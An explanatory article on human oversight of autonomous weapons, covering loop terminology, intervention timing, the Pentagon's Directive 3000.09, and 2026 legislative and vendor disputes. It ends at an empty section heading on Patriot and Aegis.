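# Human oversight and intervention points in autonomous weapons and police drones

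## What it means to have a human in, on or out of the loop

Human oversight of autonomous weapons and police drones means the ways a person can approve, redirect or stop a machine that can use force or watch people on its own. It has become a subject of its own because software has taken over tasks that soldiers and police officers once did themselves, such as flying to a location, recognising a vehicle, following someone with a camera and, in some weapons, choosing what to hit. Specialists describe the person as in, on or out of the loop, which is the repeating cycle in which the machine senses, decides and acts.

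On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and crashed into a wall, and its debris killed three civilians. Ukraine's military and its investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and several others, and believe they can prove that Russia lets artificial intelligence (AI) choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites the New York Times. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) describes the Nvidia computing module and readable object-recognition code they found inside. The title of Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) calls the whole drone autonomous, but people launched it and decided what its software should recognise. If the investigators are right, no person chose the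 final target. The word "autonomous" does not establish whether anyone could still have called the drone off.

### Three levels of control

With a human in the loop, the machine cannot take the step in question until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine takes the step by itself unless a supervising person stops it in time. With a human out of the loop, no person can approve or stop the step after activation. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, apply the three terms to one part of an attack in particular, the selection and engagement of specific targets. (An engagement is the use of a weapon against a target, from the decision to fire to the effect.)

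Weapons with a human in the loop differ from those with a human on the loop in what happens when the operator does nothing. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* (2017) illustrates this with a choice between two buttons. A weapon with a "Confirm" button holds its fire until the operator presses it, while a weapon with an "Abort" button keeps firing until the operator presses that. If the operator is distracted, overwhelmed by data or killed, the first weapon stays idle and the second keeps firing. Holding fire can also cause deaths, for example if the operator of a ship's defences misses the prompt and an incoming missile hits the ship.

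That risk explains why armed forces put people on the loop. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing supervised defences against incoming missiles, rockets or shells. These systems engage anything that meets preprogrammed criteria, because an attack can arrive too fast for people to approve each shot. The crew sits in the same vehicle or on the same base and can physically shut the system off if the software fails.

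Weapons with nobody in or on the loop are rarer but not new. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from around 1990, is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that can wait over an area before striking. It flies a search pattern and dives on enemy radars. Whoever launches it knows the class of target and the area but not which radar it will hit. In Ukraine, a swarm of ten drones attacked a field near Bakhmut about two years ago, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). In InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), the head of the Ukrainian manufacturer described the attack as a one-off test in which the drones flew to the front line and then switched to a mode for attacking any target in a given area. Piloted drones sent to look afterwards found "a couple" of dead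 Russian soldiers. The attribution of these deaths to the swarm therefore rests on the maker's account and a later inspection. By that account, people controlled only the moment of launch and the borders of the area.

Whether a human is in, on or out of the loop does not depend on how complex the machine is. Scharre and Horowitz compare a landmine with a toaster. Both run on simple mechanical switches and leave people out of the loop once someone has set them going, though only the landmine kills. They separate three things that people tend to confuse when they use the word "autonomy": the relation between person and machine, the machine's complexity, and the task that people have handed over.

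### The label belongs to a step

The radar-guided AMRAAM air-to-air missile, which fighter pilots have used since 1991, fits two of the three levels at once. The pilot picks up an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and releases the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of air, turns on its own radar, finds the aircraft and computes how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but out of it for the homing. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card written with the British defence laboratory Dstl, uses this example to show that whether a person is in the loop depends on where one draws it.

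The decision to launch relies heavily on machines. Scharre and Horowitz explain that at long range the pilot cannot see the target and depends on computer-processed radar data, together with altitude, speed and the signals friendly aircraft use to identify themselves. In one mode, the missile carries no data about the particular aircraft and engages whatever matches its parameters when its seeker switches on. The pilot keeps control indirectly, by launching only when the intended aircraft will be the only ones in the seeker's view.

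Dividing an attack into seven steps shows which steps people perform and which the weapon performs. The table compares the missile with a supervised defensive gun and a Harpy-type loitering anti-radar drone.

| Step | Air-to-air missile | Supervised defensive gun | Loitering anti-radar drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Aircraft's radar | Gun's radar | Drone's sensor |
| Identify | Computer proposes, pilot judges | Computer, by programmed criteria | Drone, by programmed criteria |
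| Select | Pilot | Computer | Drone |
| Approve | Pilot | Nobody for each shot; supervisor can stop the gun | Nobody after launch |
| Fire | Pilot | Computer | Drone |
| Guide | Missile | Computer | Drone |
| Assess | Pilot and commanders | Computer, then crew | Commanders, by other means |

All three weapons leave guidance to the machine, which Scharre and Horowitz say has been ordinary practice since the homing torpedoes of the Second World War. They also argue that guided weapons have increased human control, since a bomb that can hit one building spares the street around it. This argument is persuasive about where the force lands, but less persuasive about whether the target was the right one, because a pilot who relies on a computer's identification to approve a launch can know no more about the target than the computer shows.

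The terminology is open to dispute. The political scientist Heather Roff objected to the phrase "select and engage", which the US definition uses, because "select" may or may not include detecting the target. The Dstl card uses "in the loop" only for systems that need human input at every stage. The AMRAAM would not meet that definition, but under the ordinary usage adopted here, it has a human in the loop for its launch.

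People can also use the same machine at different levels of human control. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out an entire mission alone, and the company has advertised it with an "operator on the loop". Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, which puts a human in the loop, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out. If only a procedure requires the operator's approval, changing the procedure can remove that requirement. The Patriot air-defence system also appears in the literature under both labels.

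### A finer scale

Three levels describe this variety only coarsely. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, contained a longer scale well before the debate about weapons began. The original table ran to three pages, and later authors usually shorten it to something like the version below. The right-hand column adds the corresponding position in the loop.

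| Level | What the computer does | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts | In the loop |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a fixed time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
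| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Out of the loop for this action |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Out of the loop |

Most disputes about weapons concern levels 5 to 7, which differ in what a defensive gun would do after detecting an object flying towards it. At level 5, it displays the object and waits for as long as the operator takes to decide. At level 6, it displays the object and starts a countdown, for example of eight seconds, then fires unless the operator has pressed the stop button. At level 7, it fires and then notifies the operator, who can at most prevent the next shot.

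If the countdown were cut to two seconds, hardly anyone could use it to stop the gun. The gun would then work at level 7 in practice, even though it still had a stop button and its manual still described level 6. Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge a similar problem in existing defences, where supervisors may be unable to prevent the first inappropriate engagement but can shut the system down before it makes more. "On the loop" can therefore mean that a supervisor can stop the current shot, or only that they can stop later ones.

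A single scale of autonomy also doesn't show which task the computer is doing. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision, and gave each part its own level. A system that scans video for tanks may rank high on analysis and low on decision. The three researchers also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, an operator who used to search for targets may now watch a list of them. In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, went further and abandoned levels of autonomy altogether. A scale is still useful for specifying what a given button does, but it cannot rank whole weapons.

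### What states count as an autonomous weapon

Governments have not agreed on which of these machines count as autonomous weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, collected twelve official definitions from states and international organisations and found that they describe different things. The supervised gun in the table is a convenient test case for these definitions.

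A gun that selects and attacks targets by itself, but that a supervisor can override, counts as an autonomous weapon in the United States. The US definition covers any weapon system that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator, and it expressly includes systems that a supervisor can override. The gun also counts for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which looks for autonomy in two "critical functions", selecting and attacking targets. It falls outside the Dutch definition, which covers only attacks that nobody can stop once launched. France's definition requires a total absence of supervision, with no link to the chain of command, and France adds that such weapons do not yet exist. China's list of basic characteristics includes being impossible to stop during an attack, killing indiscriminately and being able to learn beyond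 human expectations. Britain's 2018 definition required a system that understands "higher-level intent and direction", which rules out the gun and, in Taddeo and Blanchard's view, any machine that anyone is likely to build.

A government that defines autonomous weapons narrowly can support a ban on them and still develop nearly everything other governments would call autonomous. Taddeo and Blanchard make this criticism of both China and Britain. By August 2020, thirty states had endorsed a pre-emptive ban without agreeing on what it would forbid.

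Taddeo and Blanchard define autonomy separately from human control. In their definition, a machine is autonomous if it can change its internal state in pursuit of a goal without another agent's direct intervention, and people may still operate it with someone in, on or out of the loop. They argue that automation makes intervention unnecessary but does not make control impossible. A landmine is not autonomous under this definition because it only reacts to a footstep, even though nobody can call off its explosion. A weapon can therefore be beyond human control and still too simple to be autonomous. Knowing whether a weapon is autonomous is little help in judging oversight, so the person's position has to be established separately.

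On 4 September 2026 the United Nations expert group on these weapons adopted by consensus a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems as combinations of weapons and components capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The ICRC (2026) had called the draft characterisation workable and urged states not to weaken it. An earlier draft by the group, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used the phrase "functionally integrated combination", but the adopted text refers more loosely to components "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the new wording could cover a shifting network in which one sensor finds the target, a second node confirms it and a third fires. It may then be hard to say who is "operating the system", let alone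 who could stop it. The word "capable", read literally, could also cover a drone that can fire without approval but never does.

### Where a person can step in

An intervention point is a moment or condition at which a person can or must approve, redirect or stop the machine. There are five kinds, and many systems combine several.

Before activating a weapon, a commander sets limits on the area, the duration, the type of target or the number of attacks. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) lists three practical forms of control that have emerged from the UN debate: limits on the weapon, limits on its surroundings, and supervision during use. Preset limits still apply if the radio fails or the supervisor looks away. But they are based on a forecast, so they do not exclude a bus that drives into the area an hour after launch. The Dutch government has argued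 that people who set the targeting criteria exercise control in a "wider loop", even if they have no Confirm or Abort button. Critics answer that this "set and forget" approach falls short of meaningful human control, the standard that many states and campaigners want in law.

A system that requires approval before action gives a person a Confirm button and delays every attack until they answer. This guarantees that someone is asked about each attack, but they may answer without thinking about it.

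With a time-limited veto, the supervisor needs a reason to stop the machine rather than a reason to let it act. The machine goes ahead unless the supervisor intervenes before the time runs out.

Aborting a strike after launch requires a communications link and someone still watching. Newer Tomahawk cruise missiles can take a new target in flight, while a "fire and forget" weapon cannot be recalled. A cruise missile may fly for several hours, long enough for people to enter a building that was empty at launch. Operators can reconsider the strike during those hours only if they have a link to the missile.

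Fail-safes determine what the machine does automatically, such as returning or ending the attack, when it loses contact or something breaks. Designers and commanders choose this behaviour in advance, so it is also a human decision. They can instead let the drone carry on, in which case losing the link mid-attack moves the supervisor from on the loop to out of it.

### Whether there is time

For an approval, a veto or an abort to be of use, a person has to get through several tasks before the step becomes irreversible. The condition is a simple sum:

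time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time to transmit < intervention window

The intervention window is the time between the first sign available to the supervisor and the step that can no longer be undone. The first three terms roughly follow the stages of what psychologists call situation awareness, which Puscas describes as perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. The last two cover operating the control and sending the signal to the weapon.

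Whether an operator can approve a shot at an incoming missile in time depends on the missile's speed and the distance at which it is detected. Suppose one missile flies at 300 metres per second and appears on the screen at 15 kilometres, so it arrives in 50 seconds. Another flies at 900 metres per second and appears at 9 kilometres, so it arrives in 10 seconds. If the operator needs 3 seconds to notice the missile, 8 to identify it, 4 to decide and 1 to press the button, and the signal takes 1 more, the approval takes 17 seconds. It would come 33 seconds before the slower missile hits and 7 seconds after the faster one does.

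The operator has even less time than this, because the defending weapon must fire and reach the missile before impact. If that takes 4 seconds, the windows for approval shrink to 46 and 6 seconds. To give the same operator a chance against the faster missile, the radar would have to detect it more than 18.9 kilometres away (21 seconds at 900 metres per second). Better sensors can therefore restore some human control, though a faster missile would reduce it again.

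A veto, by contrast, must come before the system fires. If the system fires 5 seconds after detection, a supervisor who suspects that the "missile" is an airliner has 5 seconds to stop it, however slowly the object is moving. For the slower target, the designers could make the system wait until 40 seconds after detection, which would give the supervisor eight times as long. The faster target leaves no time for such a delay. The length of the veto window therefore depends on both the target's speed and the designers' decision about when the system fires.

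An average is not enough, because an operator who needs 17 seconds on average will sometimes need 10 and sometimes 40. The important measure is how often the total time fits inside the window.

### Whether the person stops the mistake

Time is necessary but not sufficient. The chance that a supervisor stops a wrong action is a product of three factors:

chance of stopping it = chance of noticing it × chance of then judging it wrong × chance that the stop arrives in time

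Each factor applies only to the cases left after the one before. Suppose there are 100 wrong actions and the factors are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. The supervisor notices 90 of the actions and judges 63 of those to be wrong, and the stop arrives in time for about 50. About half the mistakes still get through, even though each factor looks fairly high. A perfect stop button would raise the last factor to 1 and stop 63 wrong actions, while keeping the same button and improving judgement from 0.7 to 0.9 would stop about 65.

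The formula also shows what changes when a human moves from on the loop to in it. A machine that waits for approval alerts the operator to the decision and gives them time to respond, so the first and last factors come close to 1. The result then depends on the middle factor, the operator's judgement. That factor can fall towards zero, making approval a formality, if the operator has automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice or miss what it does not flag despite contrary evidence.

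The factors affect one another. A supervisor who hurries is more likely to stop the action in time but probably judges worse. Puscas reports research on an "automation conundrum", in which the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when it fails. She adds that people cannot sustain constant attention in a purely supervisory role, so a design that relies on it is weak on the first factor from the start.

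The product also leaves out the harm done by blocking correct actions. A supervisor who vetoed every action would stop all the wrong ones and all the correct ones, and one mistaken veto may be enough to lose a ship under attack. Any test of human supervision therefore also needs to measure the share of correct actions that people block.

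## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons

The United States governs its autonomous weapons mainly through Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved its replacement, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The directive binds the armed services, commanders and the officials who buy weapons. It is departmental policy rather than a statute, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

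The directive's central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not define "appropriate", and it neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Its procedures are more definite. They specify who has to approve a weapon, when, and what the weapon must do if an attack does not go to plan.

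The directive excludes several kinds of system, including mines, unguided munitions, cyber capabilities and unarmed drones. It also excludes anything that is not a weapon system, such as a separate program that only proposes targets to a human planner.

### Three categories of weapon

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It can still find, identify and rank potential targets, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. The air-to-air missile described earlier is semi-autonomous, even though nobody guides it on its final approach, because the pilot chose the target aircraft before launch.

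An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects targets by itself but lets an operator stop the attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The definition doesn't specify how quickly the operator must be able to do this or how many shots the weapon may fire first. A gun might therefore qualify even if its supervisor could intervene only after the first wrong shot, as long as the Defense Department considers the damage from that shot acceptable.

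Autonomous weapons without such supervision, such as the Harpy, make up the rest.

The directive sorts weapons by their intended use, which makes sense because officials must apply the rule years before anyone fires the weapon. But two identical drones can fall into different categories if one service intends to use its drone only against targets an operator has picked and another does not. If a weapon has one mode in which an operator picks the targets and another in which the weapon does, it counts as autonomous for review. Commanders need new approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it out of an exempt category.

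### Approval before development and again before fielding

An autonomous weapon that fits none of the exemptions needs two rounds of approval. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

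Formal development starts at a decision point called Milestone B in major programmes, and after the preliminary design review in others. Engineers can therefore do early research and draw up a design before the three officials see it. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use, so tests, exercises and experiments do not count.

At the first review, the officials examine a design and a set of plans. They must verify that the weapon would allow appropriate human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects other than the target, and that its developers have a plan for testing it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool it. They also need a preliminary legal review.

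At the second review, reviewers examine results. Operators must have shown that they can exercise the required judgment with the controls and training they will have in use. Someone must watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail, and engineers must be able to reprogram it quickly if it goes wrong. This review is the natural place to measure whether a supervisor notices a wrong engagement, recognises it as wrong and stops it in time. The directive sets no pass mark for any of this. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that the department need not seek the lowest possible risk by never firing.

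A weapon that has passed review needs a second pair of reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy countermeasures it will face differ "substantially" from those the officials approved. This test is easy to apply to a missile that stays the same for a decade, but harder to apply to a drone whose makers retrain its recognition software every few weeks, because each update may be minor even if twenty together make a substantial change. The services themselves submit weapons for review, and they can ask a working group of officials from across the Pentagon for advice on whether a review is necessary.

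The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need." The 2012 version also allowed this but expressly excluded the legal review from the waiver. The 2023 version omits that exclusion, but a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the services to carry out legal reviews.

The directive establishes a review procedure, but without figures for approvals, refusals and waivers, outsiders cannot tell how strict it has been. A Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

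### Which supervised defences are exempt

The exemptions cover most of the autonomous defences that armed forces already use. The table applies the 2023 rules to some typical cases.

| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes on an aircraft the pilot chose | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that shoots at missiles approaching a crewed ship | No | Local defence against a time-critical attack |
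| The same gun, set to shoot at people approaching a base | Yes | The exemption covers only materiel, meaning equipment |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed vessel on deployment | No | Exemption added in 2023 |
| Drone that jams enemy radars by itself | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| Loitering drone that hunts any radar of a given type | Yes | Autonomous attack outside the exemptions |

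The main exemption exists because a crew under attack may have no time to approve each shot, which is also why people are put on the loop. An exempt weapon must still meet the directive's general rules on testing, training and human judgment.

The 2023 directive kept the standard of judgment but widened the exemptions, so ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) is partly right that the directive's core "remains unchanged". In 2012, the U.S. Department of Defense exempted supervised weapons that defended crewed bases from a fixed position, or crewed vehicles and ships from on board. The 2023 text also exempts networked defence, in which the weapon may be somewhere other than the base it protects. A crew next to the gun can see roughly what it is shooting at and cut the power, while a supervisor elsewhere on the network depends on the link and on what the screen shows.

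The exemption for uncrewed vehicles and vessels is harder to justify on the original grounds of keeping sailors alive. There is no crew on board to save, and the wording does not limit the exemption to sudden or massed attacks. A mistaken shot could kill people to protect a machine. The Pentagon presumably wants to avoid losing expensive drones to an enemy who knows they cannot defend themselves, which is a reasonable military aim.

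Restricting an exempt weapon to attacking equipment also protects people less than it may seem to, because equipment includes aircraft, which usually have people inside.

### When time runs out or contact fails

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or obtain further input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 text mentioned only time, and the 2023 text added the area and other constraints on the weapon's surroundings and use.

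A commander might allow a drone 30 minutes to find a launcher within a square of 5 by 5 kilometres. If the time runs out or the launcher leaves the square, the drone may not extend the search without its operator's approval. If the link is down, it has to break off. This combination of a preset limit and a fail-safe is the closest the directive comes to a fixed rule about behaviour during an attack. But the commander chooses the limits, and allowing six hours and 500 square kilometres would also comply.

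The 2023 directive slightly weakened the rule. The 2012 version required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons behave this way, while the 2023 version requires only that these measures give "sufficient confidence" that they will. The newer wording is more realistic about what tests of complicated software can establish, but someone has to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

The 2012 directive explicitly required that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform had a degraded or broken link, it could not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. For example, it could finish an attack on a tank the operator had chosen but could not look for another.

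The 2023 text omits this sentence, but the prohibition partly survives in the definitions. A drone designed to pick new targets once its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it doesn't qualify as semi-autonomous and needs senior review unless another exemption applies. Senior officials could also have approved such a drone as an autonomous weapon under the older version. But the directive no longer gives designers a plain instruction about lost communications, which drones in a jammed area are almost certain to experience. It now mentions "communications degradation" only in a long list of possible causes of failures whose consequences designers must minimise. Drones now in use over Ukraine come close to the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

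### A tank formation that scatters

The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends heavily on the phrase "specific target group". The directive defines this as a discrete group of potential targets and gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example. An operator who selects a general class, such as all tanks of a certain model, has not selected a specific target group.

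The directive does not state how long a formation remains a formation, or how far apart its members may be. For example, an operator might see ten tanks in a column and send ten drones to attack them, which need 20 minutes to arrive. By then the column could have scattered, some tanks could have reached a wood, and five more of the same model, from a different unit, could have driven into the area.

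If each of the original ten tanks has been tracked throughout, the operator's choice still identifies them, and the weapon remains semi-autonomous on any sensible reading. But drones that have only a picture of the tank model and an area to search cannot tell the ten from the other five. If they pick at random from the fifteen, each drone has a one in three chance of choosing a tank that no operator selected. The drones are then in practice attacking a class of target, and a military service that plans to use them this way should submit them for senior review.

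The department's treatment of "fire and forget" missiles suggests a possible answer. These missiles count as semi-autonomous if their users follow procedures that maximise the probability that only the chosen targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. Because certainty is not required, an operator could argue that no other tanks were likely to be in the area, so whatever the drones found would belong to the column.

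The strength of this argument depends on the delay. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres after 20 minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After 5 minutes it could be anywhere within 2.5 kilometres, an area of about 20 square kilometres. Cutting the delay to a quarter therefore cuts the area the drones must search to a sixteenth, and reduces the chance that they meet somebody else's tanks, or a civilian tractor that their software mistakes for one. The claim to have selected a "specific" group needs tight limits on time and area to be believable. The definition would be clearer if it required a group to remain identifiable until the attack.

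### The dispute over "appropriate"

The US government has defended the flexible standard by arguing that weapons differ too much for one level of human involvement to suit them all. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that the appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a weapon. For example, a ship's crew may have ten seconds to respond to an attack, while the operator of a drone that can circle for an hour has more time to decide. On this view, people can also exercise judgment well before the shot, when they decide where, when and why to use a weapon, and they need not control it manually.

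Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, considers the standard too weak because the word "appropriate" lets the Pentagon decide how much human judgment is enough. It also prefers "control" to "judgment", since a person can judge an attack soundly and still be unable to change it. It wants states to adopt meaningful human control, a standard the United States has resisted in the UN talks in Geneva.

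Defenders of the directive can reply that "meaningful" is no more exact than "appropriate", and that control can be as superficial as judgment. An operator who presses Confirm every few seconds without looking controls the weapon in a mechanical sense, but may understand less about what will happen than a commander who has no button to press but has studied the area, knows the weapon's faults and limits it to ten minutes over open sea.

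The reply is right about the buttons, but it does not answer the objection about who decides. A flexible standard works if somebody can say that a given weapon falls short of it and explain why. The Pentagon writes the standard, applies it and does not publish the outcomes. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition, which is hard to excuse as caution after more than a decade. The department could keep different levels for different weapons and still publish the factors that determine them, such as the time available for a veto or the share of wrong targets that trained operators catch in tests.

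### The quarrel with Anthropic

In 2026 the dispute extended to a supplier that wanted stricter limits than the government's own. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to permit "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with coercive measures that Liang calls unprecedented. It labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

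Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons may one day be necessary for defence. The Pentagon answered that the law and its own policies already restrict what it can do, and that a private company should have no veto over military operations.

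Both sides' positions had a basis in Directive 3000.09. The directive permits fully autonomous weapons after review, so "any lawful use" includes them, and Anthropic's terms would have ruled out something that American policy allows. The Pentagon's argument about authority is strongest where a supplier could switch off a system during a war. It is weaker against a restriction that both parties know about before they sign, since the department can then buy from another company. A promise to obey existing policy gives a supplier less assurance when the same department can change the policy afterwards.

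The Pentagon's side of the argument became presidential policy on 5 June 2026. President Donald Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this rule as applying to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, in a note to clients titled *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

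### The order to rewrite the directive

The same memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and required the department to review it every year. No revised text was publicly available in early December 2026, so the January 2023 version is the last public one.

The memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could easily be read to include the senior reviews. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A person on the loop could satisfy that definition, and so perhaps could someone who corrects the weapon after a bad strike. The memorandum does not call for approval before an attack. It also provides for a classified annex, so some of the resulting rules may never become public.

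Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum appeared. Gallego (2026) feared that a hurried revision would shorten testing or reduce commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. He asked the department to answer six questions by 26 June. They concerned safeguards against friendly fire, protection for civilians in countries that host American forces, what allies know about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group has staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

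Two of Gallego's questions concern a risk that debates about human control usually miss. An adversary might deliberately trick an American autonomous weapon into killing allied soldiers or local civilians so that the host government would close its bases or airspace to the United States. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk and how it was weighing speed against it. If he is right, a supervisor who can stop a weapon protects American access to bases and airspace as well as the people the weapon might hit. The directive already requires tests against adaptive enemies, but these tend to show whether a weapon can be fooled into missing its target, not whether it can be fooled into hitting the wrong people.

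Others want the revision to change what counts as a weapon. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software linking sensors, decisions and weapons as a single weapon system. This would close a gap, because reviewers who look at each drone separately may find an operator behind every one and never examine what the network does as a whole. It could also make the review enormous. A change to one sensor's software might alter the behaviour of every weapon on the network, and under the present rule on modifications somebody would have to decide whether the change was substantial.

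Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building an organisation to use these weapons on a large scale. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and it is due to begin initial operations on 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's approved mission is to build up cheap uncrewed forces rapidly. Each senior review takes the time of three of the department's busiest officials, so the number of new systems may strain the review process as much as any change to the directive's wording.

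### What Congress may put into law

Congress could stop the Pentagon from changing the human judgment standard on its own. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, that would write the standard and the existing reviews into law. Much of the text came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. The committee also used large parts of the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), proposed by Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot.

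The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds requirements. According to Liang, systems would have to allow human operators to supervise them and include a way to intervene or terminate. They would also need fail-safes that let people take manual control, provide controllers with adequate data for monitoring, and keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection. The Pentagon would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in an incident repository.

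For oversight, the records and the repository may be the most useful of these. The draft, as Liang describes it, requires a means of intervention but sets no minimum time for using it, so a stop button would comply whether its user had two seconds or two minutes. Records would show afterwards how long the supervisor had and what the screen displayed. As in aviation, near misses are far more common than disasters, so investigators can learn from them before many people have died. This work needs people to do it, however, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds.

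The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. Its draft would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes a further prohibition on applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Despite the headline, this provision would not ban any type of weapon. It would make the disputed standard a legal requirement but leave its meaning nearly as open as before.

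The draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents and a section on updating the Pentagon's autonomy policy, but it left more of the detail to the department. In July three House members from both parties introduced a separate bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. It would subject any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The sponsors want humans to make the final decision, but the word "or" means that oversight alone would be enough, and a supervisor on the loop provides oversight without deciding anything unless they step in. A more demanding clause would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI.

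The defence bill had not become law by 8 December 2026. In July, a Senate motion to open debate received 50 votes in favour and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026), short of the 60 it needed. The House passed its own version on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it described as negotiated text, and the House published a version the same day, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two still differed. Until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, the committee's rules on supervision, termination and records remain a proposal, and the Pentagon can still change the standard of human judgment by itself.

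## Patriot and Aegis: supervised air defence and friendly-fire shootdowns

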